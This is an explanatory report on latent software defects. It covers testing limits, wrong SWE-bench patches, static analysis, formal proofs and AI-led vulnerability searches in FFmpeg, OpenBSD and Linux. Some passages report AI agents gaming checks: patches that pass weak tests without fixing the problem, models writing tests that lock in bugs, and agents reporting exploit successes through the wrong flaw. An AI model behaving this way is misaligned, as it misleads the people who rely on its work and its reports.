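FFmpeg is a free library that many services use to process video. In 2026 an Anthropic model found a 16-year-old vulnerability in its decoder for H.264, a common video format. The decoder works on blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, and H.264 groups these into runs called slices. To smooth the edges of a block, the decoder sometimes needs pixels from the neighbouring block, but only if both belong to the same slice. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, explain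 how it decides:

1. A table has an entry for each block position, which gives the number of the slice that the block belongs to. An entry has 16 bits, so it can hold any number from 0 to 65,535.
2. At the start, FFmpeg fills the table with −1, meaning "no slice here yet". In a 16-bit entry without a sign, −1 reads as 65,535.
3. A separate counter numbers the slices. It has 32 bits and no upper limit.
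4. For each block, the decoder compares the current slice number with the neighbour's entry in the table. If they match, it uses the neighbour.

A block at the edge of the picture has no neighbour on that side, so the entry there is still 65,535. In slice 3, the decoder compares 3 with 65,535 and correctly ignores the missing neighbour. In slice 65,535, the two numbers match, so the decoder treats the missing block as real, writes a few bytes outside its memory and crashes.

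Ordinary video has a few slices per frame. A high-definition frame contains only 8,160 blocks, so even one slice per block would fall far short of 65,535. The use of −1 dates from 2003, and a 2010 restructuring made it a vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a wider search for such flaws, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

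A coverage tool would have counted the FFmpeg line as tested after the first ordinary video. Branch coverage requires each outcome of a comparison to occur at least once, but ordinary videos would have met that requirement too, because they contain both matching and non-matching neighbours. Coverage tools missed Heartbleed because the necessary comparison was absent, whereas FFmpeg's comparison ran constantly and failed only with one particular slice number.

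### What each kind of test adds

A unit test checks one small part of a program, such as a single function. A unit test for `next_order` could supply a list that ends with ORD-00417 and check that the function returns ORD-00418. Unit tests run quickly and show roughly where a mistake is, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought of.

Regression tests check that a change has not broken something that used to work. Developers often add one when they repair a bug, so that the bug can't return unnoticed. After the duplicate labels appeared, the shop's developer could add a test with ORD-99999 and ORD-100000 in the list. The test would catch the same bug in any later version, but it would be written too late to prevent the first failure.

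Fuzzing supplies inputs that nobody thought of. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and vary those further, which works poorly on the FFmpeg fault. An input with six slices runs no new code compared with one that has five, so the fuzzer isn't steered toward adding more slices. The order-label fault is also hard to find by fuzzing because it never makes the function crash. A fuzzer could find it only with a rule to check, such as "the new label must not already be in the list".

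Mutation testing measures how good the tests are. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, they can't detect a mistake of that kind. Suppose the shop tests `next_order` only with zero, one and 417 orders, and the tool changes `latest[4:]` to `latest[5:]`, which drops the first digit of the order number. All three tests still pass, because none of them uses an order number whose first digit isn't 0. The developer then adds the test with 12,000 orders, which fails because the changed version returns ORD-02001 instead of ORD-12001.

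That is a real improvement, but the original fault is still there, even though the four tests now catch nearly every small change one could make to the function. The tool can only vary existing code, and none of it handles a sixth digit.

### What tests leave out

None of these methods supplies a requirement that nobody has stated, such as room for a sixth digit in the shop's labels. Tests also run under today's conditions, although developers can simulate some future ones, for instance by setting the clock to 2038. A fake search engine that accepts connections and never answers would have exposed the web request that Devin wrote without a time limit. But developers have to think of each condition first, and they can't test against a library version that doesn't exist yet.

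The cost of later changes is outside the scope of tests altogether, because they check what code does and not how its author organised it. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, give a small example from a C++ project. The task was to send all warnings through a new function called `LOG_WARNING`. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line only. In simplified form:

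```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line of the warning\n";
std::cerr     << "Second line of the warning\n";
```

Both lines currently go to standard error, so a test of the output passes. If somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the second will still appear on the screen.

Good tests make later changes safer, as the rewrite of Bun showed, but they don't make the code easier to change. In SlopCodeBench, the structure of agents' programs usually got worse regardless of their test results.

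### AI-written fixes that pass the tests

Much of the evidence on AI-written code that passes its tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an agent gets the report and the code as it was before a human developer repaired it. The agent's patch, or set of changes, must pass two groups of hidden tests. One group failed before the human repair and passed after it, and the other consists of regression tests that passed both times. The projects' developers wrote these tests to check their own repairs, not to separate every correct solution from every wrong one.

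In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-examined the passing patches of three agents that were among the best at the time. The benchmark used only the test files that the human fix had changed. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a model write tests to expose differences in behavior between each AI patch and the human one, and these tests found differences for 29.6% of the patches.

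A patch can behave differently without being wrong. The researchers examined 77 of the patches that behaved differently and found that 22 were certainly wrong and 4 were correct, but they could not decide about the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong, though the figure could be higher if many of the undecided ones were also wrong.

One wrong patch was for SymPy, a mathematics library. Under a certain setting, SymPy rejected ordinary points, wrongly reporting that their coordinates were imaginary. The agent's patch skipped the check under that setting. Ordinary points then worked and the tests passed, but SymPy also accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

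In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied newer agents and found more errors. They used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests for 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. GPT-5 first wrote tests for affected code that the old tests had not run. It then created incorrect patches that still passed, and wrote tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

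A first draft of the new tests exposed wrong patches in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that were still uncovered raised this only to 198, but adding tests aimed at the invented wrong patches raised it to 251.

In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the code had to give a database password to another program that accepts only text. The old test used the password "secret", which is already text, so twenty-five patches passed it without converting the password. Those patches would fail for anyone whose settings stored the password as a number. This is a typical latent defect, because the code could work for years before a user had such a password.

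Some of the new tests were also wrong, so a failed test doesn't prove that the code is wrong. In 53 tasks, the tests checked for details of the human repair that a correct solution didn't need, and Yu and colleagues corrected them by hand. Excluding those tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15% of the total. The original tests had the same problem. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

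### Would maintainers accept the patches?

A project may also not want a patch even if it is correct. Lu and colleagues cite experiments in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with maintainers' judgements. In the experiment published in March 2026, four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The patches came from five models from mid-2024 to late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

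The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Even with that rate as METR's baseline, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

The reviewers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor. Only the first two are defects in the sense used here. The agents also had a single attempt, while a human contributor can normally revise a patch after comments. The result is therefore better evidence of how much work remains after the tests pass than of how many defects the patches contain.

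FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues' benchmark, applies maintainers' standards to newer models. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote 150 tasks and listed what they would require before merging a solution. Solutions that missed any requirement scored zero, and the rest were scored for quality. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition, which made the benchmark, sells the coding agent Devin. It deliberately chose difficult tasks, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on routine work. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that Cognition's public rankings have moved to version 2.0, so the scores are also dated.

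### When a model tests its own code

Agents often write the tests along with the code. If an agent misunderstands the task, it can make the same mistake in both. An agent may also get a test's expected result by reading or running the code, and then the test checks only that the code still behaves as it did when the test was written. If an agent ran `next_order` on a list that included ORD-100000 and recorded the answer as correct, the test would require a duplicate label.

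*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) measured how often models that see faulty code write tests that expect the faulty behaviour. The study used 318 faulty functions from real Java projects, each with a repaired version. One faulty function compares two pieces of text and should return true if their contents are the same, but it returned false when Java stored them differently. A model that saw this code wrote a test that required it to return false in that case.

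The researchers had 11 models, mostly from 2025, write tests, and ran each test on both versions of the function:

| What the model saw | Tests that required the bug | Tests that exposed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty code | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Only a model's description of the faulty code | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| The repaired code | 0.5% | 8.5% |

The remaining tests gave the same result on the faulty and repaired code. On average, a model's tests exposed the bug in 45 of the 318 functions when it saw only the faulty code, 52 when it saw both the code and the description, and 73 when it saw only the description. The benefit therefore came largely from hiding the code. Better models may not solve the problem, because the models that wrote the most useful tests when shown repaired code also wrote the most tests that required the bug when shown faulty code.

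A test that passes only when a bug is present can also preserve that bug. When a developer repairs the function, the test fails, and the developer may conclude that the repair was a mistake. An agent instructed to make every test pass could undo the repair.

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) studied faults that models introduced themselves. Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 233,300 short Python programs, of which 73,785 were faulty. The researchers kept only the hardest fault each model produced on each task, 6,066 in total. They then chose AI-written tests that ran as many lines or branches, or caught as many mutants, as all available tests combined.

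Depending on the method, these tests triggered 32% to 39% of the faults on average but detected only 1% to 2%. When a test triggered a fault, usually the program returned a wrong result and the test still passed. Having a model write the expected results from the task description, without seeing the code, raised detection by about 6.6 percentage points on average, but the great majority of the faults still went undetected.

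The 1% to 2% detection rate can't be generalized to all AI-written code, since Hamidi and colleagues excluded 59% of the faulty programs because their faults were easy to trigger. The models were also small, and half of the task descriptions were deliberately vague or incomplete. The gap between triggering a fault and detecting it is the more important result, because extra test inputs can't close it.

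### Does cheap testing solve the problem?

Agents can cheaply write far more tests than people would have time for, which could outweigh these weaknesses. Yu and colleagues spent $4.98 for each task whose tests they strengthened, compared with $80 for an earlier method. More direct evidence comes from *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), which compared model-written tests with existing human tests on 29 real bugs in Python projects. Tests by a model given relevant parts of the project detected 20 of the bugs (69%), while the human tests detected 5 (17.2%).

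The comparison is biased in the model's favour. Developers usually fix a bug before anyone records it if their tests catch it, so collections of real bugs contain mostly those that human tests missed. The comparison still shows that a model can write many of the tests that people left out.

Agents can also help check tests. FrontierCode runs an agent's new tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there does not detect the problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents made it practical to examine tests in much greater depth than before. But the agents were more lenient than the engineers, who identified weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

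When tests take little effort to write and run, a team can try almost as many inputs as it likes, but it still needs to know what the right results are. Yu and colleagues had a correct human repair to compare with, and FrontierCode's check needs a problem that somebody has already described. A team looking for a latent defect has neither, but it can often provide a rule that the results must follow. If the shop's owner says that no two orders may ever have the same label, an agent can try lists of around 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 orders and find the fault within seconds. If the agent has only the request for five-digit labels, it could run a million tests and report that everything works.

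## What can static analysis and formal proof catch?

Static analysers are good at finding common mistakes, but they miss most real vulnerabilities. In a test published in November 2026, a recent release of the analyser CodeQL flagged about a fifth of vulnerable C and C++ code, and flagged the repaired code just as often. A formal proof can rule out a type of failure for every possible input, and AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. But somebody has to write the specification, which can be wrong or incomplete.

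### From matching patterns to following data

The simplest analysers only match patterns, such as calls to risky functions. Suppose the shop has a page where customers look up their orders by name:

```python
def find_orders(request):
    name = request.args["name"]
    name = name.strip()
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

This permits SQL injection. If someone types `x' OR '1'='1`, the query matches every order where the customer is x or 1 equals 1, so the database returns all of them.

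A rule that looks for strings joined inside the `db.execute()` call would miss this, because the joining happens one line earlier. A broader rule could flag every database command that isn't a fixed string, but it would also flag many safe ones.

Taint analysis follows the data instead. Its rules list sources, where untrusted data enters the program, and sinks, where that data could do damage. On this function it works as follows:

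1. `request.args` is a source, so the analyser marks `name` as tainted.
2. `strip()` only removes spaces from the ends of the text, so its result is tainted too.
3. `query` contains `name`, so it becomes tainted.
4. The first argument of `db.execute` is a sink. Tainted data has reached it, so the analyser raises a warning and shows the path the data took.

The usual repair keeps the command and the name apart:

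```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
```

The database now treats whatever the customer typed as a name, never as part of the command. The first argument is fixed text, so the warning disappears.

*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found that most of them follow data through the program in a similar way. The results depend on the rules. If the shop makes names safe with its own function, which no rule mentions, the analyser raises a false alarm. If the program stores the name when the customer registers and a nightly report later puts it into a command, the analyser misses the flaw unless its rules count the database as a source.

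### Why every analyser makes mistakes

Better rules can't remove all of these errors. Suppose somebody had a perfect tool, `never_deletes`, that could tell for any function whether it would never delete the shop's orders. A programmer could then write:

```python
def contrary():
    if never_deletes(contrary):
        delete_all_orders()
```

The function deletes the orders if the tool returns yes and deletes nothing if it returns no, so either answer is wrong and no such tool can exist. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a proof that the same holds for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

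Nobody needs to write functions like `contrary`, and a tool can still be right about a great many programs if it sometimes gives no definite answer. Its designers then have to decide what to do with the doubtful cases. If the tool reports them, developers get false alarms, and if it doesn't, some defects go unreported. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 20 are vulnerable:

| | Cautious tool | Quiet tool |
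|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions flagged | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Safe functions flagged | 499 (5%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Correct warnings | 18 of 517 (3%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |

At ten minutes per warning, developers would need 86 hours to check the cautious tool's warnings and less than three hours for the quiet tool's. Many teams would choose the quiet tool, even though it misses 14 of the 20 flaws, because the cautious tool raises nearly 28 false alarms for every real flaw, and people tend to stop reading warnings when so many are false.

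### How many real flaws analysers find

Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, ran three well-known analysers on 20,000 versions of C and C++ code from 1,116 open-source projects. Half of the versions contained a known vulnerability and half contained the repair for one. The researchers counted a version as flagged if the analyser raised at least one warning in the files the repair changed.

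| Analyser | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

An analyser that recognised many of the vulnerabilities should give fewer warnings after the repairs. Only Infer's 2024 release shows this drop, and its 2026 release does not. CodeQL's newer release flagged far more vulnerable code than the old one, mainly because it flagged more code overall. A warning on repaired code may concern some other real defect, so the last column isn't a rate of false alarms.

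For example, in HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic between servers, CodeQL's 2024 release warned about a check for numbers that grow too large. This counted as a success on the vulnerable version. The repair made the program reject requests with an empty length field, which was unrelated to that check, so the same warning appeared on the repaired version. When Tang and colleagues examined the cases behind the largest drops in score, only 6 of 39 CodeQL warnings and 2 of 620 Infer warnings involved a line that the repair had changed. These were extreme cases, not a random sample, but they fit the overall figures.

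An analyser can also fail without anyone noticing. In 79% of the Semgrep cases, the tool ran out of time or couldn't read part of the code, yet every run reported success. Changing versions can also make an analyser miss vulnerabilities it used to detect. Tang and colleagues cite a study of 114 versions of CodeQL that found 21 such vulnerabilities.

Older studies checked more directly whether a warning pointed to the known flaw. In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, Habib and Pradel (2018) ran three analysers on 594 real bugs in Java projects. Together the tools found 27 (4.5%), and they rarely found the same ones. Many of the missed bugs were specific to the program's purpose and matched no general pattern. Lipp and colleagues (2022) tested six analysers on 192 known vulnerabilities in C programs, and the best one missed 47%. Combining tools raised the share found by 21 to 34 percentage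 points but also flagged more functions. The versions tested are now several releases old, but the small overlap is a good reason to run more than one tool.

Sources disagree about how often static analysis tools raise false alarms. *Memoir* (2026) cites several studies in which more than half of the warnings on real projects were false. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) found that most warnings were right but that the tools detected only a tiny range of vulnerabilities. Its results come from artificial Java code, in which flaws tend to be textbook examples, so *Memoir* is probably the better guide to ordinary work.

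### Analysers and AI-written code

A static analyser applies the same rules to human-written and AI-generated code, so a database command built by joining text should trigger the same warning in both. But the mix of mistakes may differ. Models already avoid SQL injection most of the time in Veracode's tests, while the agents on LSCBench almost always failed when a program had to withhold certain data. If models learn to avoid the flaws that analysers recognise, most of the remaining flaws will be ones that analysers miss.

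There is little direct evidence on this. Farhad and Dass cite a 2026 study in which six analysers together found only 7.6% of the vulnerabilities that formal methods had proved to exist in AI-written code, but the study has no human-written code for comparison. In their own collection of AI-written functions, most of the flagged functions were flagged by only one of the three scanners, so the tools seem to overlap little on AI-written code too.

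Analysers may be more useful to an agent than to a person, since an agent doesn't get tired of false alarms. Surikov had four Claude models repair their own Python code after another model had reviewed it. This reduced the number of warnings by 42% on average, and by 57% when the models also received the warnings from CodeQL and Bandit. But 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced a new type of warning. The study also measured the repairs with the same two analysers that supplied the warnings, which favours the method. A model could remove a warning without removing the danger, and a flaw that neither tool detects would not have counted.

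### Rules that aren't in the code

The repaired `find_orders` function no longer permits SQL injection, but it never checks who is asking, so anyone who types another customer's name can still see that customer's orders. An analyser has no general way to report this, because the rule about who may see which orders isn't in the code. The same code would be correct in a function for the shop's staff, who are supposed to see everyone's orders.

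Wrong business rules are hard to detect for the same reason. If the owner wants a discount on orders over £100 before delivery charges, and the program applies it after adding them, both versions are valid arithmetic. Mistaken assumptions about other systems are also hard to detect. If a supplier starts to send prices in pence and the shop's program reads them as pounds, the analyser finds no error because the price is still a number.

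*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* found that analysers mostly target low-level coding mistakes, and that insecure design and wrong settings have received much less attention. A team can close part of this gap by turning its own rules into patterns for an analyser to check. The shop could require every function that reads customers' orders to call `check_owner` first, and an analyser could flag each one that doesn't. This works only after somebody has thought of the rule, and it doesn't show that `check_owner` itself is correct.

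### Memory-safe languages

Choosing a memory-safe language can do more than searching for mistakes afterwards. Such a language stops ordinary code from reading or writing outside its own memory, so the mistake behind Heartbleed might have caused an error but could not have exposed the server's secrets.

Python and Java provide this protection partly by checking each access while the program runs and by releasing unused memory automatically. In Rust, the compiler does much of this work. Every piece of data has one owner at a time, and the compiler rejects code that would use the data after the owner has released it. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* explains that these rules also prevent data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once and at least one changes it.

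The best evidence of the effect comes from Android. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as developers wrote more of the new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code unchanged. Part of the fall probably happened because the old code's vulnerabilities were gradually found, but the new code also added few new ones.

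Rust's protection is incomplete because programmers can mark a passage of code as `unsafe`, which switches off some of the compiler's checks. Rust's standard library needs such passages to work efficiently. Volunteers, academics and Amazon engineers have been checking the library with verification tools, but the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* makes clear that full verification is still some way off. Memory safety also does not prevent other kinds of defect, such as the order-label fault.

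### How a formal proof works

Formal proof requires a specification, which states exactly what the program must do; a proof, which is a chain of logical steps; and a checker, which is a program that confirms each step follows from the ones before.

A few lines of arithmetic can prove that the repair for Heartbleed meets its specification, which is that the server never reads beyond the message it received. If n is the stated payload length and r is the number of bytes received, the repaired code continues only if 1 + 2 + n + 16 ≤ r, which means that 3 + n ≤ r − 16. The payload starts after the third byte, so the last byte the server copies is number 3 + n. That byte is at least 16 bytes before the end of the message whatever the values of n and r, whereas a test would have checked only one pair of values.

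People or models can write formal proofs in languages like Lean and Rocq, which come with checkers. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that this suits language models well. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again, so nobody needs to read the proof.

Before AI could help, formal proof was extremely slow. The best-known case is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

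### Proofs for 123 libraries

In a project with the verification company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this took a few weeks. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts Claude's proofs at a billion lines of Rocq.

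The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects. Developers had already written small test programs that pass a fuzzer's generated input to a library. Claude proved that 239 of these programs, once compiled, exit normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Fuzzing could not establish this because it would have to try every input, and there are about 10²⁴¹ possible inputs of 100 bytes alone.

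The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers only the parts of the library that the test program can reach, and a library may have many others.
- It says nothing about whether the output is right. An image library that always returned a blank picture would satisfy it.
- It applies to a program that does one thing at a time on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory. Most phones and servers use other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code.
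- In some cases Claude had to repair bugs before it could complete the proof, so the result applies to the repaired version, which users may not have installed.

The few weeks spent on 123 libraries and the 20 person-years spent on one small kernel aren't directly comparable, because the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets its specification, which is a much stronger claim than that it doesn't crash. The newer method also doesn't yet work on everything. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing specifications for programs it could not prove. Even so, proofs now take less effort, and preventing crashes and memory errors is worthwhile in itself, since it would have ruled out both Heartbleed and the FFmpeg fault.

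AI can now prove stronger properties too. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents at Google DeepMind proved key security properties of libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One is that an attacker who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which the checker verified. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and state what Signal should guarantee, and people have to get those right. That is far less to read than the proof, but it is still three times the length of seL4's C code.

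### Correct by the wrong specification

The checker can't tell whether a specification expresses what people want. Here are three that somebody might write for the shop's `next_order` function, assuming that every label in the list came from the function itself:

| Specification | Does `next_order` meet it? |
|---|---|
| The new label is "ORD-" followed by at least five digits | Yes |
| If there are at most 99,999 orders, the new label is not already in the list | Yes |
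| The new label is never already in the list | No |

An agent could prove that the function meets the first two specifications, and the shop could truthfully describe it as formally verified, but it would still issue duplicate labels after the 100,000th order. The first specification leaves out the requirement that matters, while the second includes it with an assumption that stops being true as the shop grows, so the latent defect has moved from the code into the specification. Only the third exposes the fault, because the proof fails on a list that contains ORD-99999 and ORD-100000.

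The same thing has happened in professional work. Cryspen, a company that sells verified encryption software, wrote a formal specification for ML-KEM, a standard method of agreeing on secret keys. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports that the specification had described a different calculation from the official standard since its first version in August 2024. Even a complete proof would have shown only that the code matched the wrong calculation. There was no complete proof to expose the mismatch, because the project's settings let the checker accept that part without one. A status file still listed that part as verified. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist wrote that the company had started revising its documentation to state more clearly what its proofs cover.

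### What a proof takes for granted

A proof applies to a description of the program, which may differ from what runs on the computer. For example, a compiler fault can make the running program misbehave even if the proof about its source code is correct. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives this as a reason to prove properties of the compiled program instead, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind did.

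In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean and prove properties of the translations. Agents tested each translation against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, but it could still differ from the original on an untested input. The work was still useful because writing a proof forces the author to deal with every odd case. After covering only 16% of CPython, it had led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

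Other software around the proof can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and finding a buffer overflow in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof didn't cover. The Ethereum Foundation lists what readers of a different set of proofs still have to take on trust, including the tools that translated the program into Lean and the wording of the theorems.

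Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their employer sells that kind of work, but the cases above support their argument. The same difficulty arises in maintenance, because each change to the code requires a new proof and sometimes a new specification. An agent may be able to redo the proof overnight, but if the shop takes over another shop and wants to keep both sets of labels, somebody has to decide whether "never already in the list" now refers to one shop's list or both.

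## Can AI find old defects before they do harm?

In October 2026, a single search by OpenAI found 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel at about $1,280 each. Searches like this are the strongest reason to expect that defects will stay hidden for less time than before. But a vulnerability remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix, and maintainers are already struggling to keep up. The searches also look mainly for security flaws in well-known software, so most technical debt remains.

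### A 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the company's unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a free operating system known mainly for its security. The bug let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it.

The bug was in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol that makes sure data sent over the internet arrives complete. TCP numbers the data, and the receiver can report which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. After each report, it removes the gaps that have been filled and may add a new one at the end of the list. The code checked the end of each reported range but not the start, which normally did no harm. A second fault crashed the system if one report removed the only gap and added a new one. That looked impossible, because the reported range would have to start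 both before the gap and after the last data already acknowledged.

The way OpenBSD compared numbers made it possible. TCP's numbers return to 0 after about 4.3 billion, so OpenBSD subtracted one number from the other and looked at the sign of the result. This works if the two numbers are fairly close. A small version with only 16 numbers, 0 to 15, shows how it can fail. Differences in this version run from −8 to 7, and anything above 7 wraps round to a negative number. Suppose the gap starts at 3, the last acknowledged number is 5, and a report claims to start at 12:

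- 12 − 5 = 7, which is positive, so 12 counts as later than 5.
- 12 − 3 = 9, which wraps round to −7, so 12 also counts as earlier than 3.

Genuine reports never contain numbers that far apart, so the bug had no effect in ordinary use. To find it, a reviewer would have had to connect two faults that each looked harmless and then notice the problem with the subtraction.

The search that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug needed little human guidance. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check suspected bugs, and reported either no bug or a bug with a demonstration. A final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen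 other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Mythos Preview also found the FFmpeg bug that automated tests had missed five million times. Carlini used the agent Claude Code to find a buffer overflow in the Linux kernel's code for sharing files over a network. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026), it had been there since 2003. The kernel's git history begins in 2005, so Qu's study of kernel bug lifetimes could not have dated a bug this old.

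### 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel

OpenAI's search looked for flaws that let somebody with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a series of AI agents that found such flaws, confirmed them and wrote a patch for each. Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, gives the results of each stage:

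| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security | About 7% of the kernel |
| Search that code | 2,308 possible bugs in 12 hours |
| Try to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine | 1,724 reproduced in 30 hours |
| Test the most promising on machines with normal protections | 1,169 demonstrations of full control and 291 of leaked information |
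| Group the demonstrations of full control by underlying flaw | 948 distinct vulnerabilities |

The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, so the 7% searched is about 2.8 million. The search found roughly one vulnerability of this kind for every 3,000 lines, in a program that security researchers have studied for decades.

A working demonstration is much stronger evidence than a static analyser's warning, but it can still mislead. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes. Human reviewers found that in 20 of these, the agents had gained control through an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. All 20 machines were vulnerable, but a patch for the assigned bug would not have fixed the flaw the agents used. OpenAI tightened the agents' instructions and added an independent check that each demonstration uses the assigned bug. Its security researchers also review every demonstration,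 patch and proposed severity rating.

Those 20 cases also suggest that such flaws were common, since agents came across them while working on something else. Fikar, in *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře*, adds that the model used in October found about five times as many flaws of this type as OpenAI's July model, even though developers had kept patching the kernel between the two. July's total must therefore have depended more on the model's ability than on how many flaws existed. The same may be true of October's, so the figure of 948 gives little idea of how many are left.

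### From a finding to a repair

The first two AI stages, searching and reproducing, took OpenAI 42 hours. People need much longer to deal with the results. The first delay is triage, deciding which findings are real and which are urgent.

At Anthropic, professional contractors check the most serious findings before the company reports them to a project's maintainers. This was slow. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April, after about a month of searching, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. This early figure reflects Anthropic's backlog as well as the maintainers'. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level in 98%. This agreement may allow Anthropic to check findings less carefully in future, which it says it may have to do.

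Filtering AI findings before reporting them can greatly reduce maintainers' work. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, triage reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). Many people who search with AI don't filter their results this way. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) reports that researchers are using GitHub's private reporting channel on a record scale. Reports to the Linux kernel's maintainers rose from two or three a week to five to ten a day within two years, according to TechSpot (2026). In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable".

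Valid reports take time too, as Michał Górny, who packages software for the Linux distribution Gentoo, describes in *The next circle of security hell* (2026). Somebody has to decide how serious each problem is, and whether the proposed fix is right and breaks nothing else. Severity often depends on how people use the program. A request that makes a program very slow may be a serious attack on a public website but no threat to a tool that one person runs at home. By the time the maintainers have worked this out, the flaw may already have a CVE entry with a severity score that is far too high, and users complain until somebody fixes it.

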